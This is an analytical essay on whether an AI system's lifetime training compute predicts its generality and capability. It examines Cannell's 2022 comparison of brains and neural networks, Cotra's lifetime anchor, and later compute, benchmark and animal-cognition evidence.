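# Lifetime Compute and the Generality of AI Systems, and Whether General Systems Need Specialist Subnetworks

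## The claim and the terms it uses

Lifetime compute is the number of basic operations a system performs while it learns. For an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, these operations are the arithmetic done during training. For an animal, they are the signals passed between nerve cells up to maturity. Developers and regulators use the training compute of an AI system as a rough guide to what it can do.

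In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, compared a few animal brains with a few AI systems and concluded that more lifetime compute brings greater generality and capability. He added that generality and performance are "independently expensive", because an efficient general system often has to combine many specialist subnetworks, which each do one kind of work.

Those two sentences hold four claims:

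1. Lifetime compute predicts ability.
2. At fixed performance, more breadth costs more compute.
3. At fixed breadth, more performance costs more compute.
4. The cheapest general system is a combination of specialist subnetworks.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Claim 1 is a correlation among existing systems, and it could hold even if breadth required no extra compute, for instance if the developers with the most compute also had the best methods. Claims 2 and 3 concern the least compute that would do a given job. Claim 4 is about how the parts of a system divide the work. Cannell offered it as the reason why breadth and performance take a lot of compute, but breadth might take more compute because there is more to learn, even in a network with no specialist parts. Cannell's wording is also weaker than claim 4 because it includes "often", so one efficient general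 system without specialists would refute claim 4 but not Cannell's version.

### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. These weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. A training program, rather than a person, sets their values. It feeds the network examples, measures how far the outputs miss the target, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the miss, makes those changes and repeats. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine these into shapes such as faces (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

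A language model is a network that processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. For most of a language model's training, its only task is to predict the next token.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. For a language model a short formula gives the total:

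training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the program works out the corrections, takes about twice as many, which adds four. Training a network with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

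Size alone therefore says little about compute. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, works through several real cases. One network with 3.8 billion parameters read 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another had only 600 million parameters but read 36 trillion tokens, and used 1.3 × 10²³, nearly twice as much. (In a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token, such as a mixture of experts, only the parameters in use enter the formula.)

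The formula leaves out the work of relating the tokens of an input to one another. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore that work because their inputs were short, at 1,024 tokens, and their networks were wide, but it matters more when inputs are very long. A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's guidelines, this method gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a model that took 370,000 chip-hours. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is more than accurate enough for comparisons that run over many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

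### What counts towards a lifetime

For a brain, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by the signals each can pass per second and by the seconds from birth to maturity. A brain with a trillion synapses, each passing ten signals a second for ten million seconds (not quite four months), would come to 10²⁰ synaptic operations. The signalling rate is a weak point in this estimate, because nerve cells can fire far faster than they do on average, and using the peak rate instead of the average can raise the total a hundredfold. Every comparison of brains with networks also assumes that one synaptic operation equals one FLOP, although the two are different things.

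The count also starts at birth, so it leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain. It doesn't separate learning from acting, because a young animal uses the same synapses for both at the same time.

For an AI system, the boundaries are set by convention and now partly by law. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists training compute above 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission does not treat this threshold as an absolute rule. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes the Commission's description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Regulators thus already use a cautious form of Claim 1.

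The first difficulty is counting the later stages of training. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, they refine it on chosen examples or reward it for good answers. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A figure that covers only pre-training therefore understates the compute that went into a recent model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that California's threshold counts both stages. The Commission's rule also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded attempts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

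Lifetime compute excludes the compute a model uses while answering, because its parameters do not change during that time. Many current models still score higher when they write out long intermediate reasoning before they reply. CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, describes how a developer can train a very large model that answers directly, or a smaller one that reaches similar performance by working longer on each problem. Two models with equal lifetime compute may therefore score quite differently if one uses more compute while answering.

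In distillation, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. The Commission leaves the compute used to train the teacher out of the student's total. That may be sensible for a regulator, but it makes claim 1 harder to test, because the student will look far more able than its compute should allow. The same problem arises with people, because a child at school learns from what earlier generations worked out, but the child's total includes none of their synaptic operations.

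### Breadth and performance as two axes

Breadth, or generality, is how many different kinds of task a system can do at a given standard. Performance is how well it does a given task. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) introduced these two axes in *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", to define stages on the way to artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system matches the median of that group, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The "Emerging" level, below these, is about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

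Four very different systems fall roughly as follows, with performance judged on the tasks that each can do at all:

| Performance | One kind of task | Some kinds of task | Very many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | Chess engine | | |
| Good | | Honey bee | Leading language model of 2026 |
| Poor | | | Language model of 2020 |

The chess engine is easy to place in the table. Morris and colleagues put Stockfish, a free chess program, at the superhuman level in the narrow column. Language models are harder to place because a single cell can't show how much their performance varies across tasks. A language model of 2020, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, could attempt translation, summaries, quiz questions and a little arithmetic, but did much of it unreliably. A leading model of 2026 attempts more and does most of it far better, though unevenly. By 2025 the best systems had solved International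 Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed counting the objects in an image among the weak points of leading systems.

The honey bee is harder to place. It flies, finds its way home, learns which flowers offer food and tells its nest-mates where those flowers are. Percentiles of skilled adults can't measure these abilities, because humans don't forage in flight, and a bee can't be given a written test. Every comparison between an animal and a language model has this problem, because the two have hardly any tasks in common.

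Breadth also depends on the standard of performance. Let B(q) be the number of kinds of task, from a fixed list, on which a system reaches standard q. As q rises, B(q) can only fall or stay level. It stays at one for the chess engine until q is beyond any human player, while for the 2020 language model it starts high and drops quickly. A system's breadth is therefore a curve, and "more general" has a clear meaning only when the standard is stated.

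Let C(B, q) be the least training compute with which developers could build a system that does B kinds of task at standard q, using the methods available at the time. Stated exactly, claim 2 is that C rises with B when q is fixed, and claim 3 is that C rises with q when B is fixed. The definition specifies the methods because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. A broad model from 2026 may well take less compute to train than a narrow one from 2016, and that would contradict neither claim.

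The list of tasks is still unsettled. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count and what share of them a general system must pass, and their scheme has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to that division in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), as the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues replaced the single grade with a profile. They propose testing a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting where it stands among a sample of adults on each.

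Both DeepMind papers rate a system by what it does, regardless of how it does it. This suits the present question, because a definition of breadth that mentioned internal parts would settle claim 4 in advance. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and point out that the human brain has modules too. By that standard, a language model that passes chess positions to a chess engine would count as one system, both broad and excellent at chess, even though the chess skill is outside the network. Anyone who credits the system with that skill should also count the engine's compute.

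### Specialists, transfer and interference

A specialist subnetwork is a part of a larger network that does one kind of work and is little used for the rest. If a researcher disables such a part, the system should get much worse at one kind of task and stay nearly as good at the others. If it gets much worse at every task, the part is important but not specialised. Even a dense network, which uses all its parameters on every input, could contain specialists if some of its parts contribute almost nothing outside one kind of work.

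Transfer is a gain on one task from training on another, as when training on Spanish makes a network better at Portuguese. Interference is a loss on one task from training on another, because the new training overwrites or crowds out what the network needs for the earlier task.

Much of the dispute over breadth depends on the balance between transfer and interference. Suppose a network must learn tasks X and Y to a fixed standard. With strong transfer, learning both takes less compute than learning each in a separate network. With strong interference it takes more, and separate parts become attractive because they reduce the interference. Claim 2 is compatible with a good deal of transfer, since it requires only that learning X and Y together take more compute than learning X alone. Claim 4 has the stronger requirement that keeping the tasks apart save more compute than sharing would have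 saved.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Comparisons of brains with networks, and of animals with one another, bear mainly on claim 1. Animal brains also bear on claim 4, since anatomists can see whether larger and more capable brains have more specialised regions. Statistics on language models test claim 1 with better measurements, but on a narrower range of systems. Whether the models' scores on many tests rise and fall together affects the first three claims. If one statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models, then "ability" in claim 1 is a fair summary, but breadth and performance become hard to tell apart in the data.

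Theory can give reasons why claims 2 and 3 should hold, and under what assumptions. Training experiments test them most directly, because a researcher can give a generalist and a specialist the same compute and compare them on the specialist's task. Two kinds of evidence bear on claim 4. Studies of the insides of trained networks can show whether specialist parts exist, but a part may exist without being the most compute-efficient way to do its work. Testing efficiency requires comparing systems deliberately built from specialists with systems that share all their parts across tasks, at equal compute.

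## The 2022 comparison of brains and networks, and its forecast

Cannell's comparison is based on a formula in which a system's ability is roughly proportional to its lifetime compute, C × T. Here C is the number of operations the system performs in one step, and T is the number of steps it takes while it learns.

Cannell meant the formula for the best systems of their kind, with flexible designs and efficient learning. The formula also assumes that a system's memory is about as large, in bits, as the data it learns from. In Cannell's figures, memory and data agree within a factor of 2 for GPT-3 and a factor of 10 for the human brain. They differ by a factor of 100 for the honey bee and 1,000 for the roundworm, so the assumption fits large systems better than small ones.

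The comparison covers 17 systems. Six are whole brains: roundworm, honey bee, lizard, cat, raven and human. Two are parts of brains, the visual cortex of the owl monkey and the language areas of the human cortex. The other nine are neural networks, from a simple handwritten-digit classifier to the language models GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Cannell took the training compute for most of the networks from a survey, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and estimated the brain figures.

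### From synapses to lifetime compute

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 10⁴ synapses. Cannell let each pass 100 signals per second and put the time to maturity at 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day:

10⁴ × 100 × 10⁵ = 10¹¹

A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10 days, or 10⁶ seconds:

10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷

The human estimate takes one more step. An adult has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and Cannell counted up to the age of 30, or about 10⁹ seconds. Human nerve cells can fire about 100 times a second but average only about once a second, which gives some 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. Cannell then multiplied by 100. At any moment most synapses are idle, whereas a computer running an ordinary network multiplies every weight at every step, even where the input is zero. Cannell therefore treated 10¹⁴ operations in a mostly idle brain as worth perhaps 10¹⁶ in a network:

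10¹⁶ × 10⁹ = 10²⁵

The animal estimates include much the same allowance in their rate of 100 signals per second. This allowance leaves the brains' order relative to each other unchanged but largely determines where they rank among the networks. Without it, the human total drops to about 10²³, below GPT-3.

| Lifetime compute | Brain or part of a brain | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | Roundworm | |
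| 10¹⁴ | | Digit reader |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ | | DQN (Atari games) |
| 10¹⁷ | Honey bee | |
| 5 × 10¹⁷ | | AlexNet (labels photographs) |
| 10¹⁹ | Lizard | |
| 4 × 10¹⁹ | | Deep Speech 2 (transcribes speech) |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | | AlphaGo (plays Go) |
| 10²¹ | Owl monkey's visual cortex | CLIP (labels many kinds of image) |
| 2 × 10²¹ | Cat | |
| 2 × 10²² | Raven | |
| 5 × 10²² | | VPT (plays Minecraft) |
| 3 × 10²³ | | GPT-3 (language) |
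| 6 × 10²³ | | Chinchilla (language) |
| 10²⁴ | Human language areas | |
| 10²⁵ | Human | |

Cannell's original table has one more row, for the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum from 2018 to 2022. They performed the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times the human figure, but learned nothing, because compute can only produce ability when it is used to run a learning method.

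### What the order of the brains can show

Most people would agree that a human is more capable than a raven, and a lizard more capable than a worm. Cannell called the ranking of the six whole brains by capability "rather obvious". It exactly matches their order by compute, and a random ordering would do so only once in 720 times.

However, the match is not specific to compute, because ranking the six animals by synapses alone or by time to maturity alone gives the same order. Synapse counts rise from 10⁴ in the worm through 10⁹, 10¹⁰, 1.2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴ in the human, and times to maturity rise from 10⁵ seconds through 10⁶, 10⁷, 2 × 10⁷ and 10⁸ to 10⁹. The six animals are therefore equally good evidence that only brain size matters, or that only the length of childhood does.

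Animals whose brain size and length of childhood don't rise together would make a better test, and Cannell discussed one. The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ nerve cells in its cortex, compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁰ in a human, and so may have more synapses. It reaches sexual maturity about 50% faster. If synapses rise in proportion to nerve cells, the whale has about 2.5 times as many, and even half the human learning time would leave its total slightly above the human one. By the formula alone, pilot whales should be about as able as people. Cannell added that the open ocean offers little to learn from, with few chances to use tools, and that a large brain is a small burden for a huge animal, so natural selection puts less pressure on the brain to be useful. Both points are plausible, but an explanation that includes them no longer rests on compute alone.

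The table's wide range also makes the fit look better than it is. The table covers 14 orders of magnitude from worm to human, and almost any measure of size would rank the extremes correctly. An error of a factor of 100 in one row would hardly change the overall trend, but it could reverse the order of neighbouring rows. Cannell put the uncertainty of the brain estimates at roughly one order of magnitude, which is also the gap between cat and raven. Most of that gap comes from the raven's longer youth, since it has less than twice as many synapses as the cat. Cannell accepted that the fine order is noisy and claimed only that the coarse order is clear.

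Among the networks, the effect of compute is hard to separate from the effect of date. AlexNet is from 2012, AlphaGo from 2015, and GPT-3 from 2020. Over those years developers acquired better methods as well as more chips, so the later networks would probably have been more capable even with the compute used for earlier ones. Cannell acknowledged this, writing that CLIP is "not simply a scaled up Alexnet". Comparing those two is still useful because they do the same sort of work. CLIP used 2,000 times the compute of AlexNet and handles a wider variety of images more reliably, but the table can't show how much of that improvement came from the added compute.

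Cannell described the choice of systems as semi-random, guided by rough importance, and made well before any calculations. The VPT comparison is an exception, because Cannell added it in a later edit, which refers to a comment by Rohin Shah. Cannell also wrote that hundreds or thousands more examples would give essentially the same result, but did not add them. The restriction to successful systems matters more, because a network that used a lot of compute but learned little would count as inefficient and so fall outside the formula instead of being evidence against it.

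### A ceiling on breadth

When brains and networks are ranked together by lifetime compute, the ranking no longer matches how broad their abilities are. AlexNet used five times the lifetime compute of a honey bee, but it only sorted photographs into a thousand categories. AlphaGo used 50 times the compute of a lizard and played Go at a professional level, but a lizard sees, moves about, hunts, hides and finds mates.

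Cannell describes generality and performance as "independently expensive," so a possible explanation is that AlphaGo's compute went into performance and the lizard's into breadth. That may well be right, but the table can hardly contradict it, because any high-compute system that is either broad or strong fits. Only a system that is both narrow and weak for its compute would be hard to explain, and the formula leaves out inefficient systems. AlexNet comes close to being both narrow and weak, since Cannell describes it as performing below human level on its single task.

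The table better fits a weaker claim, that compute limits how broad a system can be but doesn't determine how broad it will be. In the previous section's notation, a system with less compute than C(B, q) can't reach breadth B at standard q, while a system with more may or may not. Claims 2 and 3 together describe how this limit would rise. At each level of compute up to the raven's, the broadest system is a brain rather than a network, and these brains get broader as compute increases.

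Cannell partly agreed, calling compute "only a constraint on capabilities". The argument for still using it as a predictor is that systems tend to end up close to the limit, because natural selection works against brains that waste energy and competition works against developers who waste money. But this pressure only favors efficiency, and a developer who wants a Go program has no reason to pay for other abilities. Even if AlphaGo had been perfectly efficient, its efficiency would not have been evidence about breadth.

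The six brains also do not establish where the ceiling lies for networks. Engineers build networks from different designs, which improve from year to year, so a network might become as broad as a lizard on less compute than a lizard uses. One such network would be enough to refute the ceiling as Cannell drew it.

The table contains only a little evidence about specialist parts. It lists the compute of the human language areas as 10²⁴, a tenth of the whole brain's, but Cannell derived this figure from the whole-brain figure by assuming that these areas make up about 10% of the brain. The numbers therefore assume that a broad brain's compute is the sum of its specialist parts' compute, so they can't be used to test whether specialist parts reduce the compute needed for breadth. A footnote describes the language areas as "just generic cortex", which would mean that they became specialized through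 learning rather than through special construction.

### Evolution's share, and ability judged by eye

The count starts at birth, so it leaves out the reflexes, senses and brain layout that a lizard inherits. This omission is serious if the inherited part differs between animals, because two brains with equal totals may then have had very different amounts left to learn.

Cannell conceded that in the smallest brains evolution contributed far more than lifetime learning. For larger brains, Cannell replied that the genome holds only enough information to fill a tiny brain. Evolution is also slow, since it gets roughly one trial per generation while a brain adjusts itself many times a second. Cannell estimated that a human brain goes through about 10¹¹ cycles by the age of 30, which is about the number of generations since the first organisms with complex cells. In a later exchange, Cannell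 argued that a universal learning method is more powerful than genetic evolution, and that once a brain or network has one, new capabilities "emerge automatically with scale".

The reply is more convincing about innate facts than about innate design. A genome can't list everything a raven knows, but a few instructions about what to attend to and what to find rewarding could greatly reduce how much the raven has to learn. The concession about small brains also weakens the lower half of the table, where the worm and the bee account for six of the table's 14 orders of magnitude.

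The table gives no number for ability. Cannell asked readers to imagine a committee of experts ranking brains and networks by intelligence, but the ranking is Cannell's own. In a comment on the article, one reader judged Gato, a DeepMind network that plays games, captions images and controls a robot arm, less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell put it nearer to a raven, without looking up its training compute. The table's figures for a lizard and a raven differ by a factor of 2,000. If two informed people can differ by that much about one system, such judgments are too imprecise to test a formula across kinds of system, though they may be good enough to compare worms with humans.

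### Is a Minecraft agent as capable as a cat?

The longest dispute in the comments was about VPT, an OpenAI network that plays the building game Minecraft. OpenAI trained it to imitate people in 70,000 hours of video, about eight years of play, and then refined it by rewarding progress in the game. It learned to make diamond tools, which takes a long chain of steps. Cannell suggested that in many respects VPT's intelligence lies between a cat's and a raven's.

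At first Cannell also wrote that VPT played as well as trained or expert humans. An organiser of MineRL BASALT, a contest for Minecraft agents, called this "wildly false". After reading about the contest, Cannell largely agreed and narrowed the claim to making diamond tools. The two then compared forecasts for one of the contest's awards, which entrants could try to win by building on VPT. Cannell gave about a 20% chance that anyone would win it that year, which the organiser found reasonable. The organiser still rated VPT well below a cat, though the two now mostly agreed about Minecraft.

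Cannell answered with a thought experiment in which somebody builds a detailed simulation of a cat's life and records what real cats see and do. A network trained in the same way as VPT could probably learn to do well in the simulation, because hunting and ambush are no harder than Minecraft. But a cat whose brain was connected to Minecraft would probably never make a diamond tool, even if somebody rewarded it patiently.

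The organiser replied that most simulations are much easier than the real world because they are far less varied, and that VPT's method and budget would not reach the level of a cat in a simulation as varied as reality. It was also unclear whether VPT could plan or had only memorised the most common strategies of human players. Cannell pointed out that many house cats see little beyond one house, and that a cat's brainstem supplies ready-made movements such as walking and jumping, so the cortex doesn't have to learn them. The organiser accepted that rating VPT as cat-level makes more sense if much of what a cat does relies on inherited systems that the compute estimate leaves out. But in that case the cat's ability owes a good deal to evolution and less to the compute listed for it.

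Another commenter thought that cats have the same kind of general intelligence as people, only much less of it, and that no AI yet had it. The commenter argued that a patient trainer can teach a cat to follow commands, while it is hard to say what teaching VPT to do this would mean. Beating a cat at Minecraft would show narrow intelligence. Cannell agreed that the cat's brain is more general and uses compute more efficiently, but doubted that the cat is more capable "in the sense that matters for AGI". Elsewhere in the comments, Cannell explained that the comparison with animals is about rough equivalence in capability and, in the end, economic value. A faithful model of a bee's brain might come after human-level AI, because hardly anyone would pay for one.

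This changes what the vertical axis measures. Two systems can have equal economic value and very different breadth, so a ranking by value can't support a claim about generality. Even on Cannell's terms, the cat uses compute more efficiently. VPT used 25 times the cat's lifetime compute, and Cannell guessed that a network like it might need ten times VPT's compute, or 250 times the cat's, to behave like a cat in the simulation. If that guess is right, a network and a brain of equal breadth can differ in compute by more than two orders of magnitude.

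### The forecast

Cannell extrapolated the growth of training compute to estimate when the largest training runs would match each brain in the table. The extrapolation allowed for the slowing of Moore's Law, the long-running trend of chips holding ever more transistors. The estimates placed AI about as capable as a roundworm in the mid-1990s, a honey bee in 2012–2016, a raven in 2016–2024 and a human in 2026–2032. Cannell put the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2032 at 75%.

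Nvidia's next processor, the H100, would perform up to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Fewer than a thousand of them, running for a year, could reach the human figure of 10²⁵ at a cost of some tens of millions of dollars. Cannell didn't expect larger copies of existing models to be enough. New methods might be necessary too, but they would follow the hardware, because testing an idea takes so much compute. Any single run at the human level of compute would have only a small chance of producing general intelligence, so the forecast depended on there being many runs.

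Cannell thought one way the forecast could fail was that developers might find narrow systems safer and more profitable, and deliberately stop short of full generality. A commenter considered this the best argument against the forecast, since limited data and the practical advantages of small models both favour specialists. Cannell expected this choice to delay general systems by years at most, because they would eventually become too cheap and easy to build.

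In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already predicted human-level AI at about the same date, around 2028, also from an estimate of the brain's compute and the trend in chips. Because the two forecasts share a method, their agreement adds little evidence for the date, but it does show how steady the hardware trend had been for more than thirty years.

### Cotra's lifetime anchor

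The best-known forecast of this type gave a later date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from several biological quantities. One of them, the lifetime anchor, is close to Cannell's human row. According to Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Cotra multiplied a median estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain by 30 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000 because she expected networks to learn less efficiently than brains. The middle of the resulting range is about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times Cannell's figure.

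Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. Many existing networks needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, which suggested that a lifetime's worth would be too little. The anchor also implied a fair chance that somebody could have trained a transformative system by 2019, when the largest training run had used about 10²³ FLOP, but nobody had. Byrnes thought the factor of 1,000 counted the inefficiency of computers twice, and that general intelligence may need little compute once people understand how brains learn.

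Most of Cotra's other anchors were higher, some because of a "horizon length", roughly how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. Cannell disputed this idea in the comments, arguing that if long horizons increased training compute so much, the same model applied to the networks in the table would have put human-level or even monkey-level vision far in the future, even though networks already had it. The commenter debating Cannell thought this could be strong evidence but wanted to see the calculation, which Cannell had not set out in full.

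*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's report, finds that most of the report's premises held up but that its central date, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible. Alexander attributes the error mainly to underestimated growth in effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while later estimates, which John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data and projections, put the factor at 10.7. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

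Cotra was close on spending and the price of chips, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected an improvement of about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%, a tripling. She had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Alexander explains that progress is slow on easy tasks like that one, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster at the frontier. With the corrected numbers, a later version of Cotra's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

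That result falls inside Cannell's window, but the reason for it fits Cannell's formula less well. In the corrected figures, growth of 10.7 times a year comes from 3.6 times more compute and 3.0 times better use of it. Better methods contribute almost as much as hardware, but the table has a column only for hardware. Cannell could reply that the methods come from experiments that also use compute. Even so, the same 10²⁵ FLOP produces a different level of ability each year, so a fixed row for humans can't mark the point at which networks become as capable as people.

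### Past the human figure

Developers reached the compute in that row before the forecast window opened. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By about mid-2025, the institute had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

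According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. At that rate, it could perform Cannell's 10²⁵ operations for a human lifetime in less than a day.

How far this outruns the human brain depends on whose estimate one uses:

| Estimate of a human lifetime | FLOP | A network above it |
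|---|---|---|
| Cannell's synapse count, at the average firing rate | 2 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) |
| Cotra's, before the allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁴ | PaLM (2022) |
| Cannell's | 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Cotra's, with the allowance | 10²⁷ | None known |

The first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 5,000. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace developers would cross the whole range in a little over five years. Forecasts of this kind can therefore be roughly right despite very large errors about the brain. But because of those errors, we can't use the table to determine whether a network with "human-level" compute arrived in 2020 or has yet to arrive.

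Three of the 33 models above 10²⁵, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, are video generators. Their compute estimates are speculative, but if they are right, a system can use as much compute as a human lifetime and still do only one kind of work. Grok 4 suggests that larger scale does not guarantee better performance either. Its developer pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made.

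Some estimates on the list cannot serve as evidence for claim 1. Epoch AI inferred the compute of several models, including Claude 3 Opus, from their benchmark scores because the developers had published too little information. In checks on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for counting models above a threshold, but using these estimates to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

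GPT-4 was broad but unreliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with answers that METR could check. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

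The length of the time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 24 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, one of about 38 hours. Horizons rise steeply in both series, but neither series isolates the effect of training compute. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 24-fold after GPT-4 while METR's horizon grew about 400-fold, but over the same years developers also improved their methods, trained models longer on checkable problems and let them reason at length before answering.

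The newest models are weaker on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In the first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models averaged 65% against the standard Epoch sets for people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later test of six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score almost the same on Epoch's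 benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

As of December 2026, the period in which Cannell forecast human-level AI began less than a year ago, and whether the forecast has already come true depends partly on the definition used. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines general intelligence as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there by that standard, with important gaps inside many tasks. The definition leaves out physical work and social interaction, which make up much of what a human brain does and nearly all of what a raven's brain does.

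## Brain size, general ability and specialised regions in animals

Cannell ranked six animals by informal judgment. Biologists have a more careful method, in which they give many species the same tests and compare the scores with measurements of the animals' brains.

In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues report tests on 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. The two tasks each required the animal to resist a tempting mistake. In the cylinder task, the animal first learned to get food out of an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to reach in at the end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in container A three times, then watched an experimenter move the food from A to B, and had to search in B.

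Species with larger brains did better. Brain volume accounted for 43% to 60% of the differences between species on the cylinder task and on a score that combined the two tasks. The link was much weaker on the A-not-B task, mainly because the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain in the sample, got the lowest score. Brain volume relative to body mass accounted for only 3% of the differences in the combined score.

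Two tasks can't measure breadth of ability, but MacLean and colleagues also compared the scores with reports of wild primates. Field biologists had more often seen the high-scoring species inventing behaviours, using tools, learning from one another and deceiving one another. These species also ate more kinds of food. Brain volume and breadth of diet together explained 80% of the differences in primates' scores, and diet had the larger independent effect. Flexible animals may discover more foods, or a large brain may require a varied diet to feed it.

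Robert Deaner and colleagues had found a similar result in 2007 with a wider range of tests. They combined decades of published laboratory experiments on primates into one score for each genus (a group of closely related species). Overall brain size predicted that score better than brain size relative to body size did.

Later work has both weakened and strengthened these findings. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, argue that MacLean's two tasks measure different abilities, and that the cylinder task tests physical reasoning. They found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the A-not-B task. If so, part of the apparent steady rise with brain size is a single step separating monkeys and apes from the other animals. Their evidence is thin in places, though. They had A-not-B results for only one rodent species, and when they checked whether different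 tasks agree, they had only four to seven species for each comparison. MacLean and colleagues had 23 species with scores on both of their tasks, and found a correlation of 0.53.

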